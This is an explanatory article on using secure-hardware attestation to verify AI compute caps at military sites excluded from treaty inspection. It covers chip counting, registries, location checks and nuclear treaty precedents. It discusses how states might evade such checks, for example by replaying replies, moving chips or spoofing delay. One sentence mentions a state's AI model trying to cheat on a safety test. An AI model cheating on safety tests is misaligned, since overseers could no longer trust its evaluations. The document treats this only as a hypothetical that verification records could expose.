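# Hardware attestation that reports only total compute from military sites excluded from AI treaty inspection

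## What an excluded military site would report, and to whom

Hardware attestation of total compute is a proposed way to check compliance with an AI arms-control agreement at military sites that foreign inspectors may not enter. Secure hardware inside the site would count the AI chips, establish roughly where they are, and add up the computation they perform. Every few months it would release only those figures, digitally signed so that a foreign government could confirm they came from the hardware. The models running on the chips, the data they process and the purpose of the work would stay secret.

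No treaty uses such a system, and nobody appears to have published a complete design for one. Some of the parts exist in commercial products, while others have only been proposed for AI data centres in general. How well any of them would work at a rival's military site is largely a matter of inference.

### Why an agreement would count compute

Compute means computing power, and it is measured in FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A count of FLOP measures the total work done, while FLOP per second measures speed.

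Training a leading AI model takes a huge number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers run them on thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as data-centre GPUs. These chips are expensive, draw a great deal of power and sit in large buildings, so they are the most obvious part of AI for a treaty to count.

The alternative to limiting compute is to limit what AI systems can do. Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider both approaches in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* and judge caps on inputs, such as total FLOP, to be relatively feasible. Caps on measured capabilities would protect the balance of power better, but they would require tests that work even when a developer tries to fool them, and nobody has such tests. The drawback of capping inputs is that algorithms keep improving, so the same number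 of FLOP produces more capability each year, and a state with spare compute can use it to find better algorithms. A FLOP cap might slow a race enough to stabilize it, but capabilities would still increase.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements that experts on each side can validate for themselves. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. AI has no equivalent instrument for detecting a harmful system in advance. A FLOP total is one candidate for a cruder instrument, since it measures a physical quantity, though not the one that people ultimately care about.

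Fujimoto and Benz, however, repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that nuclear weapons need heavy infrastructure, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. If dangerous systems can be built with little compute, counting large stocks of chips will miss them. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered compute would escape any system. The case for counting compute depends on their expectation that the most powerful models will need far more than that and will carry most of the risk to international security.

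### Exclusion, and the three roles it creates

Armed forces would be among the first to ask for an exemption. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which relies on AI to sort battlefield information for commanders and also covers nuclear command, control and communications. An inspector visiting a data centre that serves such a system could learn what data it takes in, how fast it works and perhaps how to disrupt it. Few governments would give a rival's inspectors that access in exchange for the right to inspect the rival's sites.

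Leaving these sites out entirely, however, would defeat the agreement's purpose, because a state could keep every civilian data centre under the limit and run its largest training job on a base. Aarne and Petrie think that verifying government and military development projects could matter more to other states than verifying commercial ones, which seems right. The total-only report is a compromise under which inspectors stay out but the site reports a few numbers.

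An excluded enclave is a military computing site that an agreement exempts from routine inspection. The host state owns the enclave and physically controls it and its chips. The host state is also the prover, meaning it has to show compliance. The verifier, which checks compliance, is either a rival state or an international body acting for all the members.

An attestation is a statement about a device's identity or state, signed with a secret key held inside the device. A distant party can check the signature to confirm that the device issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

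A valid signature shows where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. If the host state has extracted the key, or has found a way to run chips without the meter recording it, the verifier will receive a false statement with a valid signature. Most of the technical difficulty of the proposal arises because the host state has physical control of the meter, at a site the verifier cannot inspect.

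### A specimen report

Suppose that an excluded enclave holds 8,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. The H100 has a nominal peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, that is, 989 trillion operations every second. A 90-day quarter contains 7,776,000 seconds. The most that the enclave could do in a quarter is therefore

8,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

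No real site would get there, because chips wait for data, sit idle between jobs and break. The figure is a ceiling.

Suppose that the agreement caps each excluded enclave at 10²⁵ FLOP a quarter, a figure invented here to keep the arithmetic easy. The cap is about 16% of the ceiling. With every chip at full speed, the enclave would reach the cap in just under 15 days, and at 40% of peak speed it would take about 37. Alternatively, 1,300 of the chips could run at full speed all quarter while the other 6,700 were idle.

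The report needs more than a chip count. A verifier who knew only that the enclave held 8,000 chips would know that it could perform six times the computation the cap allows, but not whether it had exceeded the cap. If the cap were above 6.2 × 10²⁵, the most those chips could perform, the count alone would show that the site had complied, and the parties would not need a meter. The agreement depends more on metering as the cap falls further below that maximum.

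The aggregate report is the only message that leaves the enclave. No standard format exists, so the one below is made up, with values from the running example. One version gives figures, and the other shows only whether each figure is within its limit.

| Field | Version with figures | Version with limits only | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site label | Enclave 07 | Enclave 07 | Matches the report to an entry on the agreed list of excluded enclaves |
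| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027 | 1 January to 31 March 2027 | Fixes the 90 days that the report covers |
| Chip count | 8,000 | Within limit | Allows comparison with the number of chips declared |
| Coarse location | Inside an agreed circle 200 km across | Within limit | Gives some assurance that the chips have not gone elsewhere |
| Total operations | 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Within limit | Allows comparison with the cap of 10²⁵ |
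| Challenge | A random number that the verifier sent for this period | The same | Stops the host state from sending an old report again |
| Signature | Made with a key inside the secure hardware | The same | Ties everything above to the hardware |

Only the count, the location and the total carry information about the site. The other fields are the envelope. Everything else stays inside:

- the model, including its name, its size, its abilities and whether the chips were training it or merely running it;
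- the data, which at a military site might include intercepts, imagery or weapons designs;
- the code;
- the users, whether a branch of the armed forces, an intelligence agency or a contractor;
- the timing of jobs within the quarter, since a burst of work in one particular week could give away an operation.

Of the details the report omits, the type of workload matters most to the verifier. A total of 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could come from one big training run or from a finished model answering staff officers' questions for three months.

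The version with figures also reveals how heavily the site is used. Anyone who has the chip count and the total can divide the total by the ceiling and find that the enclave ran at about 13% of its capacity. Four such reports give a year's record of activity at a military site. A cautious host state will prefer the version with limits only because it withholds this information. A suspicious verifier will not, because it would have no figure to compare against other evidence, such as the site's electricity use.

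### Where the idea comes from

A short passage by Aarne and Petrie comes closest to a published statement of the idea. Their paper is the last of three on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, a proposed add-on for AI chips that puts an auditable monitoring processor inside a tamper-protecting enclosure. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the series. Aarne and Petrie suggest that government and military development projects could "plausibly" be air-gapped, meaning cut off from every outside network. Only "minimal, verifiable statements of compliance" would leave the "high side", the classified part of the system.

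The suggestion is hedged, and the passage doesn't specify what those statements would contain, though the surrounding discussion suggests more than a FLOP total. Aarne and Petrie imagine data centres that keep verifiable records of most or all of their activity. A state could use such records to prove, for example, that one of its models had tried to cheat on a safety test, when other governments might suspect it of inventing the story to slow them down. A site that reports only its total compute could not prove this. The total-only report takes their idea of a minimal statement to its extreme, which should make it easier for a military to accept but also makes it less informative.

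Two of their caveats also apply here. Hardware in one data centre provides no evidence about what happens in another, so a host state could send honest reports from its declared enclave indefinitely while running a secret site elsewhere. Verification is also useful only if the threat of a response gives the parties a reason to comply and to keep proving that they do.

They also say that a cap on total deployed data-centre compute would not need flexHEGs, since good tracking of the semiconductor supply chain would be enough. Outsiders could in principle estimate how many chips a country has by following them from the factory. But supply-chain records cannot show how much computing the chips have done since delivery, so the operations field is the part of the specimen report that most needs a trusted device on the site.

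### The nuclear precedent: paragraph 14

Diplomats have faced a similar problem with submarine fuel. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are accounting rules and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Mayhew (2023) explains in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* that the safeguards cover nuclear material in peaceful use, while the treaty bans only explosive military use. A submarine reactor falls between the two because it is military but legal, and a state might divert its fuel to a bomb.

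The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text for safeguards agreements, usually called INFCIRC/153, covers permitted military use of nuclear material in paragraph 14. A state that wants to put safeguarded material to such a use must first tell the IAEA. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful activities, and that the material will not go into weapons while safeguards are off. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or the circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

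While material is outside safeguards, the state must keep the Agency informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports. The Agency's consent covers timing, procedure and reporting. The Agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

The INFCIRC/153 arrangement is structurally very close to an aggregate report. The military activity is exempt from inspection, a total is still reported, and the text itself protects the secrets. The total goes to the Agency, which may not pass what it learns to any state, though its governing board and certain staff may receive specific information they need for their duties. An AI agreement could copy that arrangement, so that an international body held the figures and the rival learned only whether the host state had complied, but a rival might not accept that.

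Paragraph 14 is the closest legal model for an excluded enclave, but its main weakness as a precedent is that no state has used it in more than fifty years. Mayhew wrote in 2023 that it was unclear what a paragraph 14 arrangement would contain because no state had made one. That had not changed by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia and Brazil were in talks with the Agency, Brazil over what the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, calls "special procedures" under a separate regional agreement. South Korea had held its first technical consultation on 8 October. A South Korean official told the newspaper that the main challenge was to let the Agency verify that no material is diverted while protecting military secrets.

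The talks have also revived a dispute over who approves such arrangements. When states negotiated the model text, the Agency's Director General proposed requiring the Board of Governors to approve each one. Mayhew recounts that the negotiators refused, partly because they did not want any state to block a use that the treaty allowed. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that on 18 November 2026 China's ambassador told the Board that it and all member states should decide how the Agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the Agency already has the authority to negotiate. An AI agreement that excludes military sites would need to specify who approves an exclusion, and states might still argue about it the first time a state requested one.

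Critics think the provision was a mistake from the start. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, calls it a loophole that creates a "safeguards gap". Once the Agency stops following the fuel, it loses what specialists call continuity of knowledge, and a total supplied by the state does not restore it. The same complaint would apply to any AI treaty that let an army report its own FLOP, which is why one would want secure hardware to produce the number.

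Compute is harder to verify than uranium in one respect. Nuclear fuel still exists after use, so inspectors can measure it when it comes back under safeguards, but computing operations leave behind no material to measure. If the meter was wrong in February, examining the chips in April would not recover the true total, although logs or electricity records might give a hint. An AI agreement would also be harder politically, because it would have to bind the leading military powers, whereas INFCIRC/153 applies to states that have already renounced nuclear weapons.

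### Diplomacy in late 2026

There is no compute treaty, and the United States and China are not close to one. Their presidents ended a two-day summit in Washington in September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but the passages of the two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) do not mention a limit on chips or computation. A Taiwanese news report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN), gave 27 November as the date of the next session.

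Earlier that month, after the presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

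## How chips prove their identity and are counted

The chip count of 8,000 in the specimen report is useful only if it matches 8,000 real chips. A host state could type any number into a form, so the count has to come from the chips themselves. Each chip signs a reply that no other chip could have produced, and a separate process adds up the replies without counting any chip twice.

Chips that can sign such replies are already on sale. NVIDIA introduced the feature, which it calls GPU confidential computing, with the H100. It creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates code and data from the machine's operator. The customers are companies that rent data-centre GPUs and want proof that the hardware is genuine and that its owner cannot read their data.

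Using the replies for a treaty count is still only a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades twenty mechanisms by readiness. It rates chip registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. It rates AI accelerator attestation that meets the standard governments would need one grade lower, as still requiring R&D.

### From a fused key to a signed reply

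The secret, or private, key that signs an attestation has a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can use it to check a signature but not to produce one.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how the H100 uses such keys. They had to intercept traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip, because NVIDIA has not published full specifications. Their account and that in *EnclaveX* (2026) give roughly this sequence:

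1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. Nobody can rewrite it afterwards. NVIDIA also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
2. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) that carries a valid signature. It also takes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. This recording step is called measured boot.
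3. The chip mixes its fused secret with some of those fingerprints to produce a second pair of keys, the attestation key. It signs the new public key with the device identity key, which ties the two together. Altered firmware would produce a different attestation key.
4. The verifier sends its challenge, a fresh random number called a nonce.
5. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs the report with the attestation key.
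6. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because compromised software at the site could supply a false one.
7. The verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain, as it might after a key leaked. It then compares the measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware.

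The fused key and the circuitry that protects it are the root of trust, since every later step depends on them. NVIDIA does not claim that its design protects them against sophisticated physical attacks.

The nonce guards against the reuse of old replies, which is a much easier way to cheat. Without it, a host state could record 8,000 valid replies in January, move the chips to a secret site in February and submit the recording in March.

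A verifier also has to trust that NVIDIA has not kept copies of the keys or issued certificates for chips that do not exist. Researchers have looked for identities that do not come from the maker. A physical unclonable function derives a key from tiny random variations in the silicon, though Ansari reports that its security and feasibility for AI chips need more research. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method that identifies a GPU by small timing differences in its memory and needs no vendor key. The method is meant for customers who rent a GPU, however, and treaty verifiers would have to assume a far more determined cheat.

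### Fitting a commercial tool to a closed site

The commercial process requires an online connection. Intel's attestation service can check an NVIDIA GPU and an Intel processor together, but Intel warns that the service depends on NVIDIA's verification service and that a long delay may cause the nonce to expire. An air-gapped enclave could not use such a process without changes.

The site would not need an internet connection, because only the nonce has to enter and only the reply has to leave. A courier could carry both on a disk, and the verifier could do the online checks elsewhere. But the deadline for replies would have to allow for the courier's journey, and a long deadline creates problems for counting the chips.

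According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, each revocation query identifies the certificate being checked, so a verifier that looked up Enclave 07's certificates one by one would give NVIDIA a list of the chips at a military site. The verifier would do better to download the complete list of revoked certificates and search it privately.

A more serious limitation, that confidential computing worked on only one GPU at a time, seems to have eased. Gu and colleagues could test only single GPUs, and Ansari still described it as a single-GPU feature in April 2026, which would rule it out for large training runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes systems with several GPUs and encrypted links between them. Counting chips does not strictly require multi-GPU support, since each chip signs its own report. But a GPU must reset to enter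 or leave confidential mode, so operators would rather leave their chips in that mode while they work.

There is also no common standard. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) describes the existing tools as a patchwork and argues that governments cannot base an agreement on them until someone writes precise specifications.

### What the default report would reveal

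A commercial customer wants to know a lot about the machine it is renting, but a military wants a rival to know almost nothing about its machines. *GPU Claims* lists what NVIDIA's software can extract from a GPU's report, and Gu and colleagues found 64 measurement records in the report. The last two columns of the table below are inferences about a military site.

| Detail in the commercial output | What a rival could learn | What a count needs |
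|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | The chip's class and so its approximate speed | The class, if the site holds more than one |
| Unique device identifier | The movements of one chip between reports and between sites | Proof that the chip is registered and has answered once |
| Driver and firmware versions | Which known security flaws the site has not patched | A yes or no on whether the versions are approved |
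| Firmware and configuration measurements | The exact software and how the site has set it up | The same yes or no |
| Secure boot and debugging status | Whether the chip is open to interference | A yes or no |
| Connections from GPUs to switches (optional) | How the site has wired its chips together | Nothing |

The measurements are hashes, but anyone who obtained a chip's measurements could easily decode them by matching them to reference values. NVIDIA supplies its reference values through a public service, and the examples shown by the IETF, an internet standards body, are labeled with the product and version number.

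In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that an auditor should treat a machine as insecure as soon as someone discovers a flaw in the software version it runs. A treaty verifier would therefore want the version number, but a military would not want to disclose it because it could reveal that a machine has a known flaw. A device inside the site could check the version against an approved list and report only whether it is on the list.

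The GPU's report measures the chip's own firmware and settings, so it does not identify the model or the data. But in the full commercial arrangement, a protected mode on the server's main processor produces a second report, which measures the software loaded there at launch. An excluded enclave would have to omit that report. NVIDIA's list contains no total of operations, and a valid reply does not establish where the chip is. Existing attestation therefore covers only one of the three figures in the aggregate report.

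### Turning replies into a count

To turn replies into a count, the verifier needs a registry that lists the public keys of every chip the agreement covers. Ansari compares chip registries to nuclear material accounting because they would track each chip from the factory to its destruction. The maker can safely hand over public keys because nobody can forge a signature with them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could record the identifiers of chips in a data centre and compare them with the declared inventory. Inspectors could not do this in an excluded enclave, so the verifier would have to rely on signed replies from the chips. The verifier would send a nonce, collect the replies and discard any with a bad signature, an old nonce, a revoked certificate or a key missing from the registry. The count is the number of different keys that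 remain, so a chip that replies more than once is still counted once.

The replies also need a deadline. Suppose a host state has declared two excluded enclaves with 8,000 chips each, but has secretly moved 2,000 of the 16,000 elsewhere. If the verifier counts one enclave on Monday and the other on Friday, and sees only totals, the host state can truck 2,000 chips from the first to the second in between, and both sites will report 8,000. If every site has to answer the same nonce within the same hour, the host state won't have time to move the chips, and the total will be 14,000.

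A deadline of a few days, which a courier might need, would make the trick possible again. The sites could instead deliver their replies to a sealed on-site device with a trustworthy clock, and a courier could collect the results later. The deadline does not stop a chip at a secret site from answering over a cable as though it were in the enclave, so detecting this requires evidence of the chip's location.

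### Hiding the serial numbers

If the rival received the 8,000 keys themselves, it could match them against sales records and learn which suppliers serve the military. It could also compare the keys from one quarter to the next. If 500 keys moved from Enclave 07 to another base shortly before a crisis, the rival would learn something about the host state's plans.

A simple solution, modeled on INFCIRC/153, is to let an international body hold the registry and check the replies, so that the rival never sees the keys. A host state that distrusted the body's security could instead put a counting device inside the enclave. The device would check every reply against the registry and release one signed number. Both sides would need to inspect the device before installation, because the verifier would worry that it inflated the count and the host state would worry that it leaked the keys.

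A chip could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, to prove that its key is in the registry while concealing which key it is. The usual construction is a hash tree. The registry's keeper hashes the keys in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash stands for the whole list. A chip can show that its key is on the list by giving the hashes along one path through the tree. For a registry of about a million keys, the path has 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The zero-knowledge proof confirms that such a path exists without revealing it.

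But anonymous replies would let one chip answer 8,000 times, so each reply also needs a tag computed from the chip's private key and the current nonce. The same key and nonce always give the same tag, so the verifier can reject duplicates, even across different sites. Next quarter's nonce will give every chip a new tag, which nobody can link to the old one without the private keys.

The standard for the security chips in personal computers already includes a method for anonymous replies, called direct anonymous attestation. NVIDIA's list of claims shows no equivalent, and the H100's normal reply includes the chip's own certificate. Adding anonymous replies would require at least new firmware from NVIDIA.

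Anonymity would also limit what the verifier learns about missing chips. The verifier would know that 100 registered chips had not answered, but not whether they were the same 100 as last time, which matters a good deal once chips start to break.

### A quarter at Enclave 07

Chips in large clusters fail regularly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the failure rate "non-negligible" and lists how to replace broken hardware securely as an open question for systems that tie chips to a fixed group. A treaty count would face much the same problem.

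In this invented example, the registry assigns 8,100 chips to Enclave 07. At the start of the quarter, 7,900 are in servers and 200 are spares. During the quarter, 60 chips fail and technicians replace them with spares. On the day of the count, another 40 are not running because of a faulty power supply.

| Condition on the day of the count | Registered chips | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|
| Working in servers | 7,860 | 7,860 |
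| In servers without power | 40 | 0 |
| Remaining spares, plugged into a test bench | 140 | 140 |
| Failed and removed | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 8,100 | 8,000 |

This produces the total of 8,000 chips in the specimen report, including 140 spares. A chip needs power to sign, so the spares are counted only because someone plugged them in. If an agreement exempted spares from signing, the host state could keep those 140 chips anywhere.

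The verifier must now decide how much the 100 silent chips matter. At its nominal peak speed, one H100 could perform about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in a 90-day quarter. If all 100 were secretly working elsewhere, they could perform 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 8% of the invented cap of 10²⁵. Gloria Z does a similar calculation for 100 hidden GPUs in a data centre of 10,000, and finds that they would need about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, a research group that works on AI risk.

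An 8% uncertainty might be tolerable for one quarter, but it would grow. If 60 chips are reported as failed every quarter and nobody checks, 720 will be unaccounted for after three years. Together they could perform 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a quarter, more than half of what the cap allows the whole enclave.

The agreement would therefore need a procedure for failed chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which adapts nuclear verification methods to AI hardware, describes inspections at facilities where states eliminate chips. A host state could send its failed chips to such a facility, where inspectors would watch their destruction without entering the enclave. Some militaries would object to letting even broken hardware leave a classified building.

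After a chip is destroyed, the registry would retire its key. If a retired key signed another reply, either the chip had survived or someone had copied its key, and both would justify an investigation. For chips that leave for repair, the registry could use a status similar to the temporary hold that NVIDIA's certificates can already carry. New chips, such as the 60 replacements for the next quarter, would be registered before delivery.

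### A minimum, when a cap needs a maximum

If the hardware and the keys are sound, 8,000 valid replies prove that at least 8,000 genuine registered chips were switched on during the count. The enclave could still hold more, such as another 4,000 in the next room that are disconnected from the counting system.

Attestation establishes only a minimum number of chips, so it cannot by itself show that a state is below a treaty cap. A host state could lower its count by preventing some of its chips from responding to attestation requests. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about training clusters, where an operator could report some devices and conceal the rest.

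The registry partly solves this if it covers the whole country. Suppose it assigns 100,000 H100-class chips to the host state, and 98,900 respond on count day from all its sites, civilian and military. At most 1,100 registered chips can be working somewhere in secret. At peak speed, those 1,100 could perform 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a quarter, nearly as much as the cap allows one enclave. An agreement should therefore limit how many registered chips can fail to respond and require the host state to explain each one, so that concealing a chip counts against the state.

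Signed replies cannot reveal chips that were never in the registry, such as smuggled chips, older chips or chips from a factory the agreement does not cover. Verifiers have to find these through outside evidence, such as electricity use or intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the declared ones.

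O'Gara and colleagues describe a mechanism that could help inside a declared site. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of any chip that tried to connect to it and would refuse to exchange data with unauthorized ones. Unregistered chips in the next room could not then easily join a training run on the registered chips. They warn that a few compromised devices might connect separate groups of chips, which would defeat the restriction without tampering with every chip.

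### New START's unique identifiers

The United States and Russia have long experience of counting weapons by serial number. The US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, from the START I treaty, defines a unique identifier as a production number that never repeats. The inspected party applied it to its own missiles, using its own technology. This gave the inspected party more control than it would have under a chip treaty, where the chip's maker installs the key.

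New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the parties kept a database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons covered by the limits, notified each other about them, and confirmed the data with inspections. The notification format published by the US Department of Defense has spaces for each item's identifier, the coordinates of the change, whether the item was deployed, and the new total. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year.

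Washington and Moscow therefore gave each other much more than an aggregate report would contain, including the identity and location of individual weapons. A military that will not do the same for its chips is asking for more secrecy than the two governments had for their strategic missiles, although a missile's serial number reveals little about how the missile works.

An inspector had to read a missile's number in person to verify it, whereas a chip can sign a reply remotely. Attestation could replace the part of an inspection in which someone checks numbers against a list, but not the part in which the inspector looks around and notices an unlisted missile.

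New START also shows what happens when a party withdraws its cooperation. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending participation in the treaty, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The numbers still on the missiles were of little use without inspections. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, which carries an ABC News report, says that both countries nevertheless stayed within the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief US negotiator, told ABC that American intelligence could tell whether Russia was complying.

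New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the US and Russia were holding no talks on a replacement.

A host state could end attestation just as easily, by refusing to pass the next nonce to its chips. The verifier would then be worse off than the United States was in 2023, because satellites can photograph missile silos and submarine bases but not chips inside a building. If the parties resumed attestation after three years, the old keys would still let the verifier challenge every chip in the registry and count how many still responded, but it would have no keys for the chips the host state had acquired in the meantime.

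## How chips could prove where they are without exposing the site

If the host state moved chips from Enclave 07 to a secret site and had them respond over a cable, the count would still be 8,000.

The harm from moving a chip depends on the rest of the system. If the chip's meter is sound, it keeps recording operations wherever the chip is, so a move within the country does not change the total. A move still matters because the verifier can compare a site's report with its electricity use only if the chips are there, and because a chip in a country outside the agreement may drop out of the system altogether. Country-level precision is enough to detect an export, but detecting a move to a secret hall 5 km away takes precision of a few hundred metres, which is much harder to achieve and which a military is less likely to allow.

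### Timing a signed reply

GPS is the obvious tool, but the host state controls the antenna. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites researchers who faked GPS signals for about $200. Satellite signals may not reach chips inside a data centre anyway. IAPS favours a method based on delay, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

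1. A landmark, meaning a server whose position the verifier already knows, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs a reply with its attestation key.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The landmark subtracts the time the chip needed to sign and converts the rest into a maximum distance.

The calculation is

d ≤ c(t − p) / 2,

where d is the distance from landmark to chip, c is the speed of the signal, t is the round-trip time and p is the processing time. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. If 1 millisecond remains after the subtraction, the chip is at most 150 km away, using the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300,000 km per second). Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which brings the limit down to 100 km.

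A cautious verifier would subtract from the round-trip time only the shortest time in which the hardware could possibly sign. Suppose the verifier believes that signing takes 5 milliseconds, but the host state finds a way to make the chip sign in 4. The landmark then subtracts a millisecond too much, and a chip 150 km away appears to be right beside it.

An unsigned proposal builds on the IAPS study of the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Each landmark would take several measurements, typically 20, and keep the fastest, because congestion can only add delay. The proposal cites experiments that located machines to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

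### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The host state can delay a chip's reply, but it cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip whose owner has delayed the reply. So a landmark in a forbidden place cannot show that a chip is absent from it. To rule out that place, the verifier needs proof that the chip is close to somewhere else far enough away.

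IAPS illustrates this with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach it. At the speed signals travel through fibre, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, so it cannot be in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. That circle includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the owner has not shown that the chip is outside China, though it may be.

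Which chips pass the test depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. If it assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the test can only place the honest Tokyo chip within about 1,400 km of Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the test no longer clears the chip. IAPS expects this assumption to produce such failures often, perhaps in more than half of cases. Assuming the slower speed of light in fibre clears more honest chips, but it also lets a dishonest operator make a chip appear closer than it is, because radio and laser links through the air run at almost the full speed of light. A chip 150 km away could use such a link to pass as one within 100 km.

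Ordinary internet traffic also takes detours. A cheat can avoid them with dark fibre, spare cable that owners lease for private use. This can make a distant chip answer as quickly as a closer one on the public internet, though it can't beat the physical limit. IAPS roughly estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a government could easily afford.

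Location systems that use delay to estimate actual distance, as some do, are easier to fool than those that treat it only as an upper limit. IAPS cites attacks that used added delay to shift a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Against a host state, the verifier should use delay only to set a maximum distance, calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, and ask for a direct line so that chips at the declared site can respond quickly enough to pass.

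### A site with no outside line

An air-gapped enclave has no such line. Points on the Earth's surface are at most about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes longer than 133 milliseconds is consistent with a chip anywhere on the planet. A courier can therefore carry replies on disk for a chip count, but not for a location check. The site would have to open a live connection, if only for a minute each quarter, and its commanders would want assurance that it could carry only the challenges and replies.

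Delay measurements can also reveal too much. With one landmark the verifier learns only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle, but with three or more it may be able to work out roughly where the base is. The host state can prevent this by delaying its replies. In the specimen report the chips are inside an agreed circle 200 km across. A landmark at the centre would accept any reply within 0.67 milliseconds, the time light needs to travel 100 km and back. If equipment at the site held every reply until just before that deadline, the verifier would learn only that the chips were inside the circle. The parties would need to draw the circle so that the base was not at its centre.

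A reply that travels by fibre, however, can cover only 67 km each way in 0.67 milliseconds, and cables rarely run straight. The landmark would therefore have to be fairly close to the base, on the host state's soil, and IAPS warns that agents could break into it there. It cites research which found that an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated position by about 700 km. A verifier might put landmarks in its embassy and consulates, which the host state's police need permission to enter, but few bases have a foreign consulate within 67 km.

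Some military sites also restrict radio transmissions, since an enemy can locate the transmitter. The timed exchange couldn't use a radio link at these sites, but it could use a cable. A GPS receiver doesn't transmit, so it would comply with the restriction, but the host state could feed it false signals.

Location checks work less well for chips on a ship or in a mobile command post. Each check shows where a chip was for a fraction of a second, and a truck can leave a 200-km circle in an afternoon. Challenges at unpredictable times would make secret moves riskier, but they would require the site to keep its line ready all quarter. An agreement might instead require mobile chips to return to a home base for each check, or put them under a separate, much smaller cap.

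### One region, several regions or a beacon

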